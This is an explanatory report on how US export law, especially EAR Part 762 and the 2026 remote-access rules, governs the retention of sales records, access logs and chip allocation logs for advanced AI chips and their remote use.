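# Access Logs and Record Retention for Advanced AI Chips and Related Technical Data in the United States and Europe

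## What access records are, who holds them and why governments want them

Access records for advanced AI chips are the documents and machine logs that show who received a chip, who has used it and who has opened its design files. Companies make nearly all of them for their own reasons, chiefly to get paid and to keep track of expensive equipment. Governments restrict where the chips may go but cannot watch every one, so they want these records. The US restrictions are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian and dual-use items. A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses, and may be a machine, software or know-how. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR.

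In this report, "advanced AI chips" means processors, and servers containing them, that are powerful enough to fall under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the EAR's control list. The usual measure of processing power is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operation rate, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000 (2,000 × 8).

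An access log records, usually automatically, when a person or account reached a system, room or file. A usage record shows how much computing a customer received, on which chips and for how long. A login entry alone does not show whether the customer used one chip or ten thousand.

### One server, from factory to remote customer

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the routes a server holding eight such chips might take to a buyer. Some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others from resellers, which work with a few large distributors. The resellers are numerous, mostly small and scattered across the world, so servers are hard to trace once they reach a reseller.

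Suppose a company in California builds a server and sells it, under license, to a data center operator in Malaysia. The sale produces a purchase order, a commercial invoice and a statement of who will use the server and for what. Before the server leaves the country, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS and the customs service can read these filings. The carrier issues an air waybill or a bill of lading, and its logistics system generates tracking data along the way.

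When a server arrives, the operator's warehouse writes a receiving report, and staff enter the server in an inventory log, typically by serial number and rack position. A door log should record anyone who later visits the machine. TAMU-CC's *PE-8 Visitor Access Records* (2025), an ordinary example from a Texas university, calls for the purpose of each visit and the name and organization of the person visited. It has facility managers review the entries every quarter and sets a retention period of 365 days. A retention period is how long someone must keep a record, counted from an event specified in the rule.

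The cloud provider, which rents out computing power, may be the operator itself or a tenant in the operator's building. It opens an account for the customer, logs each login, and sends a monthly invoice. Its software assigns particular chips to particular jobs and records each assignment in an allocation log. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), call such providers record keepers by technical necessity, since they need this data to bill customers, manage their machines and show that they delivered the service they promised.

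From these records the provider can work out roughly how much computing a customer consumed. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

computing used = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

If each of the eight chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that for a full day, the customer has used 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 × 8, or about 2.8 × 10^20 operations. The invoice for that day should charge for 192 chip-hours. If the allocation log showed only 96, the discrepancy would need explaining. The utilization rate, here 40 percent, is the least reliable figure in the calculation. Where the provider does not measure it, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the provider assume a default value or infer one from power consumption, which makes the result an estimate.

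The last party is the remote customer, which has its contract, its invoices and its own history of jobs. The provider's records on this customer are only as good as its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. A login identifies an account but not the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, whose headquarters location can determine whether a US license is needed.

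No single party in the supply chain has all the records needed to trace a chip. The exporter has records of the buyer and shipment, while the cloud provider has records of the account and job. The inventory log links a serial number to a place in a rack, and the allocation log links that place to a customer. An investigator needs both to trace a chip from its export license to the person using it. Under the EAR, a server builder is not liable for what a reseller does later unless it had "knowledge" of the diversion, which includes being aware that diversion was highly probable. A foreign reseller is also liable, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that US officials could trace the chain through foreign companies' files without formal cooperation from the governments concerned.

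### Using a chip without importing it

A customer in Shanghai can send data and code over the internet to a server in Malaysia, run the code on its chips, and receive the results while the chips stay in Malaysia. This is remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who never takes possession of them. Export controls did not cover it for most of their history.

In an advisory opinion answering a company's questions about cloud computing, BIS (2009) explained that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. A separate provision still barred services that the provider knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, but a provider that could not see what its customers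 were running would seldom have known that it was providing such help.

One passage of the letter concerns computers sent abroad under a license exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. The company argued that a cloud system assigns work dynamically, so no one could tell which machine a given user had reached. BIS accepted this and concluded that the bar did not apply where access to individual systems could not be distinguished. That conclusion depended on the absence of any record, such as an allocation log of the kind described above, that could connect a person to a machine.

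BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014. As a result, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then introduced a license requirement for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China.

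US authorities suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, its agents made on-site checks with Singapore's police. Investigators could use Nvidia's records to establish what Megaspeed had bought, but they would need usage records from the companies that operated the chips to find out who ran jobs on them.

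Physical checks also have limits. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy machines with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace the real servers during an inspection. Dummy machines run no jobs and earn no fees, so usage records for the same weeks would have been harder to supply, though a determined company could forge those too.

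*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls on chips assume an ability to verify who uses the chips and for what after the sale, and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. It proposes building verification into the hardware. Company records are an older source of such evidence and, unlike the proposed hardware verification, already exist.

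### Design files

The know-how behind a chip includes layout files, which describe the geometric pattern of every layer and which factories use to prepare their production tooling. The EAR call such know-how "technology", and the US arms rules call it "technical data". The term "controlled technical data" covers both, meaning design, production or other know-how whose release the law restricts. The 2009 letter exempted computing capacity but not this know-how. Non-public manuals, instructions or plans that a provider sent to a foreign user were subject to the EAR.

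Accessing a layout file can therefore be an export in itself. An engineer in another country who opens the file has received the technology. Showing the file to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the EAR treat as an export to that person's country. Nothing is shipped, so there is no waybill, and the only evidence may be a line in a file server's log giving the account, the file and the time. The law firm Benesch notes that handing over access information, such as passwords and keys, is akin to releasing the technology itself and needs comparable authorization.

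### Five duties that are easy to confuse

Talk of "recordkeeping requirements" runs together several obligations, and a company can meet one while breaching another.

The general rule in BIS's *Part 762*, the EAR's recordkeeping chapter, applies to records "made or obtained" by a person involved in a covered transaction. It does not require anyone to create records, so a provider that never logged which customer had which chip does not breach the rule by having no such records. The chapter makes an exception for certain licensed exports to Libya, where the license holder must record, among other things, any other parties who may get temporary access to the items, but it has no equivalent requirement for AI chips.

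Retaining a record means keeping it for the required period, which is five years under Part 762, and producing it means handing it over when an official asks. BIS may inspect and copy the records at no cost to itself, and it can issue a subpoena if a company in the United States declines to cooperate.

Reporting means sending information to the government on a schedule, without waiting for a request. BIS lets approved foreign data centers, known as validated end users, receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Every six months, these data centers must send BIS an inventory of the items they have received, with the dates of receipt, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). An operator that files every report on time may still fail to meet its retention duty if it deletes its logs after a year.

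Monitoring, the last of the duties, supports real-time oversight, which means observing a chip's location or use as it happens, or soon enough to intervene. A compliance check examines stored records after the event to see whether a company followed the rules. Part 762 supports compliance checks but does not require monitoring.

How far governments should move along this range is disputed, mostly because of concerns about confidentiality. Heim and colleagues think providers should in many cases keep the data themselves and release it only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. They see a case for mandatory reporting of customers' very large training runs. They suggest verifying less risky activities through spot checks and riskier ones through continuous monitoring.

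### Where the obligations come from

No single law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom prescribes an access log for AI chips. A company has to work out its duties from export law, license conditions and cybersecurity law.

Export law is the broadest of these and the least specific about logs. Part 762 lists contracts, correspondence, notes, books of account and financial records, but does not name login records, allocation logs or inventory logs. Its last item, "other records pertaining to" covered transactions, could well include a receiving log made by a party to the export, although Avellar and Grunewald read the list as excluding inventory logs. The argument for including a record of a customer's login two years after delivery is much weaker.

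License conditions are more specific, and they bind only the companies that accept them, so two data centers with identical servers may have to keep quite different records. An applicant for validated end-user status must promise BIS that it will keep the records the scheme requires and allow US officials to make on-site reviews. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a similar condition for certain chips sold to China, where approval depends on the recipient screening its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

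Cybersecurity law, including the European Union's rules on security logging, comes closest to requiring access logs as such, but its purpose is to catch intruders. A security log shows when an account signed in, but need not show where the account holder's parent company is headquartered. Retention periods also follow the needs of security staff. Under a 365-day rule like the Texas university's, any entry from before May 2024 would have been gone by the time BIS asked Nvidia about Megaspeed.

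Some rules make records practically necessary without mentioning them. For example, a data center that must limit the computing it supplies to certain customers can hardly prove that it complied without usage records. Other duties are only proposals so far. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, propose that cloud providers report each customer's total computing to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

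## Working out which records US export law requires and for how long

Part 762 of the EAR sets the basic recordkeeping duty for companies that export advanced AI chips from the United States. To apply it to a particular file or log, a company must determine whether Part 762 covers the transaction and the person holding the record, whether it lists that type of record, and whether an exemption applies. If the record must be kept, the company must then determine whether a copy can replace the original and when it may delete either.

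This description of Part 762 is based on the text in force on 17 August 2026. BIS amended Part 762 again in its November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the November rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for licensing chip exports worldwide. Several license exceptions were removed with it, so some of the cross-references in Part 762 have probably been removed too.

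### Which transactions count

Part 762 applies to exports of commodities, software and technology from the United States. It also applies to any known reexport of the item from one foreign country to another, transfer between parties inside one country, transshipment through a third country, or diversion. A separate clause covers exports to Canada when someone in a third country has an interest in the item or the item looks likely to be sent on to another country. A final clause covers any other transaction subject to the EAR, meaning any over which BIS has jurisdiction.

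In September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security added transfers within a country to the list of events that restart the retention period. The 2021 edition of its rules, *Part 762—Recordkeeping*, covered reexports, transshipments and diversions but not these transfers. The addition matters for AI chips because a data center operator in Malaysia can sell used servers to another operator there without an export filing. If the US exporter learns of that sale, its retention period for the original shipment starts again.

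The duty also applies to negotiations connected with a covered transaction. A preliminary inquiry that the seller turns down does not count as a negotiation, unless it proposes a deal that a reasonably prudent exporter would expect to end in a violation. If a buyer asks the price of 50 servers and the seller replies that none are in stock, the seller may delete the exchange. If the buyer had added that the servers would go on to a military institute in China, the seller would have to keep the message even though it refused the order. Records of such refusals can help investigators, since a buyer turned away by one seller may well try another.

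### Who must keep records

Anyone subject to US jurisdiction who takes part in a covered transaction, whether as principal or agent, must keep the listed records. BIS expressly includes forwarding agents. Part 762 also applies to any person, in the United States or abroad, whom another EAR provision requires to make and maintain records.

The California server builder from the earlier example clearly has a duty to keep records under Part 762, and so does the freight forwarder that files the shipment's details. The Malaysian operator may have no such duty if it has no US presence, bought its servers through a local reseller and holds no authorization from BIS, although it is probably the only party with an allocation log. If it does hold a license or a validated end-user authorization, BIS can require it to produce the records that the authorization obliges it to keep, even though it is outside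 the United States.

The November 2026 rule will extend US export law to more foreign operators. Under it, an overseas data center that begins to supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 may need a license for chips it already has. BIS places that requirement on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Part 762 refers to the recordkeeping provisions for an operator's license application, its supporting documents and, if BIS approves the application, the license conditions.

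### What is on the list, and what is exempt

The main list has twelve items, most of them ordinary business papers such as contracts, financial records, memoranda and invitations to bid. For a chip sale, these include the purchase contract, the emails about it, the ledger entries and any notes of a call in which the buyer explained why it needed the servers. A second list cites about fifty other provisions of the EAR that have their own recordkeeping requirements. These include provisions on shipping declarations, statements by Chinese end users and reports on high-performance computers.

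Companies need not keep copies of documents they submitted through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, but they must keep the records they used to prepare them. Applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, for example, involve both kinds of record. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications for the H200 and comparable chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The Federal Register notice (2026) requires applicants to certify, with supporting data, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of what the company ships to customers for use in the United States. They must also list any remote end users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. An exporter that files this list through SNAP-R may discard its own copy, but it must keep the emails in which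 it collected the names and the sales ledgers behind the 50 percent figure.

BIS exempts 36 kinds of document from its recordkeeping requirements. Most are clerical, such as check request forms, packing material certificates and sales summaries. The exemptions date largely from 1996, and a few are poorly suited to the chip trade. For example, warranty certificates are exempt unless they cover certain firearms and are issued for an address outside the United States. BIS has widened this firearms exception since 2021 but has not made an equivalent one for AI servers, even though a warranty certificate could link a serial number to a foreign address.

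Inspection certificates and goods quality certificates are also exempt. An exporter of H200s must have an independent US laboratory confirm the chips' performance, which the laboratory may do by testing a sample from each batch. The exporter would be unwise to treat the laboratory's report as exempt, even though it resembles an inspection certificate. The report proves that the exporter met a condition of the license policy, and the license itself may require the exporter to keep it.

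### Whether login and allocation records count

Neither list names login records or chip allocation logs, so whether they must be kept depends on the catch-all item at the end of the main list. That item covers "Other records pertaining to the types of transactions" to which Part 762 applies, if a covered person made or obtained them.

The first argument for including the logs is that those words are broad. A record need only pertain to a type of transaction, and an allocation log showing who used an exported chip has some connection with its export. The exemptions, which include a freight forwarder's vessel log, a draft number log and a log of mailed expense invoices, support this reading. BIS would have had no reason to exempt such minor logs by name unless the general words would otherwise have covered them, and it has not exempted login or allocation logs. The earlier items on the list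 also support including allocation logs. A provider that bills by the chip-hour calculates its invoices from the allocation log, which makes the log a supporting financial record.

However, a customer who logs in two years after delivery is buying a service, and the export is long over. Under BIS's 2009 advisory opinion, that service is not subject to the EAR, so the login would not pertain to a covered transaction. Lawyers also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Here those items are mostly commercial papers that people write and exchange, unlike a machine-generated record of every job on every chip.

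BIS has also asked for detailed records by name when it wanted them. The list requires exporters to keep the serial numbers of certain exported firearms but has no such item for chips. One of the cross-references covers "any logs or records created for multiple exports" to companies on the Unverified List, which are foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm. For its 2024 validated end-user program for data centers, BIS required each applicant to describe its physical and logical access controls and to submit an information security plan that included a logging and monitoring plan, as Export Compliance Daily reported. If Part 762 already required every operator in the export chain to keep such logs, BIS would have had less need to ask for a plan. This is weak evidence, though, because a plan for making logs goes further than a duty to keep those that exist.

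The November 2026 rule weakens the objection that use of a chip is separate from its export. According to Morrison Foerster, the new control applies to transfers inside a country, including a change from a permitted use to supplying restricted customers with computing above a set limit. It applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Part 762 lists in-country transfers among the transactions it covers. When a data center exceeds the limit, its allocation log is therefore the most direct record of a covered transaction, and the 2009 opinion gives the operator little support for deleting it.

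So the answer depends on who holds the log and what the chips are doing:

- A provider in Virginia that rents chips to a customer in Ohio, and has never exported them, has no export to which the log could pertain.
- An overseas operator whose license limits the customers it may serve should treat the log as required. Even if the license does not mention logs, the operator would have trouble proving compliance without one.
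- An operator that serves restricted customers but stays below the limit is in between. The catch-all may not reach its logs, but they are its best evidence that it stayed below.
- An exporter that receives usage data from a customer, perhaps as part of its due diligence, has "obtained" a record about its own export. If the data arrived by email, it is also correspondence, which the list names outright.

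Another clue is BIS's estimate of how long record retention takes. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies submit their information requirements to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for approval, with estimates of the time each takes. In the January 2026 Federal Register notice, BIS estimated less than one minute for the requirement entitled "Five Year Records Retention Period", compared with 29.7 minutes for a license application and three minutes for a filing in the Automated Export System. BIS did not expect the H200 policy to increase the retention estimate, despite the customer screening and lists of remote users that come with the policy. The OMB file for the retention requirement, reproduced in OMB.report's *EAR Part 762*, contains all of Part 762 as it stood in March 2020, so the estimate seems to cover the catch-all as well.

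A minute is enough to file an existing invoice, but far too little to design and test a system that records the use of thousands of chips. BIS appears to have estimated only the time needed to file existing records. However, federal paperwork rules let an agency leave out the effort that businesses would spend on their records anyway, and cloud providers already make allocation logs for their own purposes, so the estimate may leave out the work of making those logs. The estimate is good evidence that BIS does not expect companies to create logs for its benefit, but much weaker evidence that they are allowed to delete the logs they have.

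### Originals and copies

A company must keep each required record in the form it received or created, unless its copying system meets certain conditions. The original of a signed contract is the signed paper, and the original of an allocation log is presumably the file as the software wrote it.

BIS's rules require a copy to reproduce the original completely, accurately, legibly and durably, and the system that stores it must be able to print it. The system must also keep the first version of each record and log every later change, with the time and the name of the person who made it, in a form that nobody can alter. The company needs written procedures that identify who runs the system and how staff check its quality. It must also record where, when, by whom and on what equipment each record was entered.

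These conditions affect a common way of saving storage, which is to keep detailed log entries for a few weeks and then replace them with daily totals. A daily total might show that a customer used 192 chip-hours, but not which chips the customer used or when. A company that must keep the log therefore cannot rely on daily totals as a complete reproduction. Compressing the file does not raise this problem if the company can restore every entry.

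The requirement that a system be able to print its records dates from when companies kept paper files. A log with one line per minute for each of 1,000 chips grows by 1.44 million lines a day, which would fill 28,800 pages at 50 lines a page. The company only has to be able to print these pages, and no official is likely to want them all, but the example shows how much such logs differ from the memoranda and bids on BIS's list.

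Companies must also be able to find the records they keep. If a company spreads its records over several systems, it needs a way to link those about the same transaction. A system that stores digital images must be able to retrieve all records of a transaction from the name of a party, a country or a reference number on an original document. Login entries often contain only an account number, so a company that treats them as required records should keep the register that matches accounts to customers for just as long, so that the entries can still be traced to customers.

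### When the five years begin

The retention period is five years, counted from the latest of several events. For a chip sale the relevant ones are the export from the United States, any known later reexport, transfer, transshipment or diversion, and any other termination of the transaction. (Records of foreign boycott requests have a starting date of their own, the day on which the company receives the request.)

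Suppose a company exports servers on 10 March 2026. It learns that the buyer reexported them on 5 September 2027, and its contract with the buyer ends on 30 June 2029.

| Event | Date | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Export from the United States | 10 March 2026 | 10 March 2031 |
| Known reexport | 5 September 2027 | 5 September 2032 |
| End of the transaction | 30 June 2029 | 30 June 2034 |

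The company must keep its records until 30 June 2034. By then, a purchase order from the day of export will be more than eight years old.

Counting the retention period from the date of the record is an easy mistake. Many logging systems automatically delete entries at a fixed age. If a login entry from 1 July 2027 is a required record of this sale, a system set to five years will delete it on 1 July 2032, almost two years too early. To avoid this, the company has to link each entry to a transaction and leave the deletion date open until the transaction ends.

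Termination is the hardest of these events to assign a date to. BIS accepts a termination "formally in writing or by any other means", so the date is open to dispute when a sale comes with years of support. The transaction might end on delivery, on final payment or when the support contract expires. A cautious company uses the latest of these dates. If it ships servers in several batches under one contract, it should also keep the contract until the retention period for the last batch has ended.

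A later discovery can extend the retention period again. Suppose the exporter in the example learns in January 2034 that the servers changed hands in December 2033. That transfer becomes the latest known event, so the exporter must keep the records until December 2038. If it had learned of the transfer in 2035, after lawfully deleting its files, Part 762 would not require it to reconstruct them. Because the period depends on the latest known event, a company has some reason not to ask what happened to its chips, but not asking is risky because the rules treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

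### Requests that stop deletion

A company may not destroy a record that BIS or any other government agency has asked for, even after the five years have passed, unless that agency agrees in writing. BIS applies this rule to informal requests too, such as a phone call or an email from an official. The rule also covers records connected with a voluntary disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation to BIS.

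For example, once the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed, Nvidia could not delete those records, even ones it had already kept for longer than required. It would have had to suspend any automatic deletion that affected them. The restriction has no end date, so even if an investigation goes quiet for years, the company still needs written permission before it deletes any of the records.

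As worded, this restriction covers any record that an agency requests, whether or not it is on BIS's list. A login log that the company was free to delete becomes protected once an official asks for it. For companies under investigation, the dispute over the catch-all therefore matters mainly for logs that they deleted before anyone asked. Officials have reason to make their requests early and to name the logs they want, since the restriction applies to "a certain record or records" and a vague inquiry may leave room for dispute about which records it covers.

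Under Part 762, a company that receives a request for records needs to quickly identify which systems hold them and stop those systems from deleting them. How BIS obtains the records, and what it can do to a company that has destroyed them, are matters of enforcement.

### Ten years for sanctions records

Some chip transactions also fall under US economic sanctions, which have a longer retention period. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of these sanctions, which restrict dealings with certain countries, companies and individuals. Since 12 March 2025, its general recordkeeping rule, in section 501.601 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has required records to be kept for ten years, up from five. OFAC made the change after Congress, in April 2024, doubled the time the government has to bring a sanctions case.

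OFAC counts its ten years from the date of the transaction, while BIS counts its five years from the latest event in the life of the export. A company holding property blocked (frozen) by sanctions must keep the records for as long as the property stays blocked and for ten years afterward. OFAC also requires a "full and accurate record" of each transaction, which is harder to satisfy with existing papers than Part 762's duty to keep records "made or obtained".

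Both sets of rules apply when an item subject to the EAR is part of a transaction that OFAC also regulates, such as the sale of a server to a company that OFAC has blocked or to a buyer in Iran. An OFAC license does not remove the recordkeeping duty. Part 762, for example, requires companies that hold a specific OFAC license to keep a special record for certain exports to Libya.

An ordinary sale to an unsanctioned data center in Malaysia does not trigger OFAC's rule, and neither does a buyer's Chinese nationality alone. A country can be in Country Group D:5 without being under comprehensive economic sanctions. BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to extra license requirements. A company on that list may be under OFAC sanctions too, so an exporter has to check both the Entity List and OFAC's sanctions.

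When both periods apply, the company must keep the record until the later date. If the sale of 10 March 2026 in the example had been subject to sanctions rules, OFAC's period for the sale would run until 10 March 2036, after BIS's period ends on 30 June 2034. A payment or service in June 2029 could count as a separate transaction with its own ten-year period. BIS's period can also end later than OFAC's. If the contract had run until 30 June 2033, BIS's five years would have ended on 30 June 2038, after OFAC's period for the original sale.

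How long to keep screening records is less clear. Before a sale, exporters commonly check the buyer and its owners against the sanctions lists. If they find no match, OFAC probably does not regulate the sale, and only the five-year rule in Part 762 applies to the search results. But the government has ten years to bring a case alleging that a blocked person secretly owned the buyer, and the search results would be the exporter's main evidence that it checked. An exporter that deletes them after five years could comply with Part 762 and still lack the evidence to defend itself.

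## Recording who uses the chips in a data center under US rules

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export law gave data centers little reason to record who was using their chips, because BIS's 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, left the sale of computing capacity outside the EAR. BIS focused on what the customer received. It applied the same reasoning to software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could host commercial or dual-use software on a US server and let people abroad run it without making an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology. A provider relying on this position needed evidence of what had left its servers, such as download logs or settings that blocked downloads, but not evidence of who had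 logged in.

BIS has since restricted remote use in stages, without giving up that position altogether. In Wiley's view, the November 2026 rule keeps part of the position but narrows it materially. A provider that supplies a lot of computing now has to know where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing the customer can use, neither of which BIS previously required it to know.

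### The company that receives the chips

The headquarters test first applied to buyers of chips and only later to people who rent them. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced AI chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even if the chips are delivered elsewhere. A Shanghai cloud company therefore cannot avoid the license requirement by buying through a Malaysian subsidiary.

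In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This put the requirement in doubt, because the rule had moved the part covering the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the requirement had stayed in force. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) points out that the original section applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company, whereas the section BIS relied on in May 2026 has no such condition. An exporter could therefore violate it without knowing who owned the buyer.

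Records of an ownership check would not excuse a violation of that kind, but they could help show that the exporter took care. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate. Exporters that find past unlicensed sales should consider disclosing them. Since companies change hands, an exporter needs a dated record of who owned the buyer at the time of shipment and which documents the exporter relied on.

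BIS was more lenient toward data centers that already had the chips. The guidance does not require genuine operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of them "until further notice". Hogan Lovells takes this to mean that continued use would not breach General Prohibition Ten, the EAR's ban on knowingly dealing in illegally exported items. But the guidance does not excuse the original shipment, so the exporter's records of that sale could still matter.

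### H200-class chips sold to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote users in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS reviews applications to export these chips to China or Macau case by case only if the applicant supplies a set of certifications or commits to supplying them before export. Otherwise, BIS presumes that it will refuse the application.

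BIS also presumes it will deny a license when a Chinese-owned company wants the same chips for a data center outside China. A Shanghai company therefore faces a stricter test for H200s in Malaysia than in Shanghai, which gives it a reason to rent computing in Malaysia from someone else.

Only the exporter deals with BIS, but the ultimate consignee, the company that receives the chips in China, holds most of the facts about users. The first column of the table lists the main items that BIS requires the exporter to supply. The second lists the records that a company would ordinarily need to support them.

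| What the exporter supplies | Records that would support it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| US sales figures, and evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within the 50 percent limit | Sales ledgers, shipping records | Exporter |
| Confirmation that no military or listed party will get remote access | Screening results, account approvals | Mostly the consignee |
| A description of the consignee's KYC procedures | The written procedures | Consignee, with a copy at the exporter |
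| A list of intended remote end users with links to eight named places | A customer register showing each ultimate parent | Consignee, or another party that knows the users |
| Verification that cloud providers and their users will restrict access to trained models | Contracts, download logs, user screening | Consignee and its customers |
| A description of physical security at the site | Site plans, guard procedures, door logs | Consignee |
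| A laboratory's confirmation of the chips' performance | Test report | Laboratory and exporter |

BIS's explanation of the policy sets a higher standard for KYC than the regulation does. BIS writes there that it expects the consignee to use "rigorous" procedures to screen its customers and keep out unauthorized remote users. The regulation requires the exporter to obtain a description of the procedures and pass it to BIS. It does not specify which identity documents a customer must produce, how often the consignee must repeat its checks or how long it must keep the results. A description of a few pages could meet the requirement, but proving later that the consignee followed its procedures would require the screening results for each account.

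The requirement to list remote end users is stricter. It covers Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, so a data center in Shanghai would probably have to name nearly all its customers. It sets no minimum amount of computing, so even a company renting one chip belongs on the list.

Before it decides on an application, BIS can check the customer list for anyone the policy bars from remote access, including companies on the Entity List and military or military-intelligence end users. Being on the customer list does not disqualify a customer. But BIS asks for "intended" users at the time of the application and sets no general schedule for updating the list. Unless the license requires updates, BIS may never learn of a customer who opens an account a year later. The consignee's register would show when that customer opened the account.

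The conditions for cloud services also cover what customers make with the chips. The exporter must verify that neither the consignee nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to any end user not disclosed in the license application, or without permission from BIS. On a plain reading, a developer that trained a model on these chips and published its weights would break this condition, because anyone could download them.

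The consignee and its cloud customers are also prohibited from giving a barred party remote access, directly or indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips, which would seem to include a chatbot. A provider's allocation log could show which customer had used the chips for training, but not who used the resulting chatbot months later, when it might be running in another data center. Only the chatbot's operator could have records of those users, and the records might identify them by just an email address.

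The exporter is thus vouching for conduct that it cannot observe. BIS has announced that it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the most revealing evidence will usually be in China. The records BIS can most easily obtain are the exporter's copies of what the consignee told it. An exporter would benefit from keeping the consignee's original answers as well as the summary it submitted, so it can later show which statements were its own.

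### Renting out computing under section 744.24

Under section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, whether a license is required depends on how much computing a data center supplies and to whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around controls on chip shipments.

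BIS still does not license individual logins. The new control, like the older ones, applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips, and it covers remote access as one possible use of those chips. Anyone making one of these transactions needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center supplying a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is there. The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, equivalent to 750 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each. BIS reviews applications case by case.

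Whether an exporter violates section 744.24 depends on its knowledge at the time of the transaction. Suppose the California server builder ships 1,000 such chips to the Malaysian operator in March 2027, after the operator mentions in an email that a Shanghai developer will rent all of them. The builder then has knowledge, and its license must cover that use. If the operator instead signs the Shanghai contract in August, after the shipment, and the builder had no reason to expect it when it shipped the chips, the builder has not violated the section.

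The operator needs a license in that second case. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use within one foreign country, so chips can be transferred without leaving their racks. The dates when the operator agreed to the change and when the customer first gained access could therefore both matter, along with the export date in the builder's files.

#### Identifying the customer behind the account

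A provider needs to know more than a customer's address to determine whether the customer counts toward the limit. A company registered in Singapore counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing. A login from Shanghai may come from an employee of a German manufacturer, whose computing would not count just because of where the employee logged in. Network addresses in an access log can give a provider reason to ask questions, but the provider cannot identify a customer's parent company from them.

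BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes finding out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns a stake in a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This is broader than the headquarters test. For example, a Chinese investor might own 30 percent of a Singapore company without making it count as headquartered in China. The provider still has to find out about the investor, and should record why it concluded that the company did not meet the headquarters test.

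Supplying restricted companies indirectly also counts. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation, rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. A data center that sells to such a reseller has one account, one invoice and one corporate parent on file, none of which shows who is running the jobs. To know whether it is indirectly supplying restricted companies, the data center needs the reseller's customer list or a contractual limit on resale, preferably with a right to check. Some resellers will be reluctant to name their customers to a supplier that could approach those customers itself.

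#### What counts toward the limit

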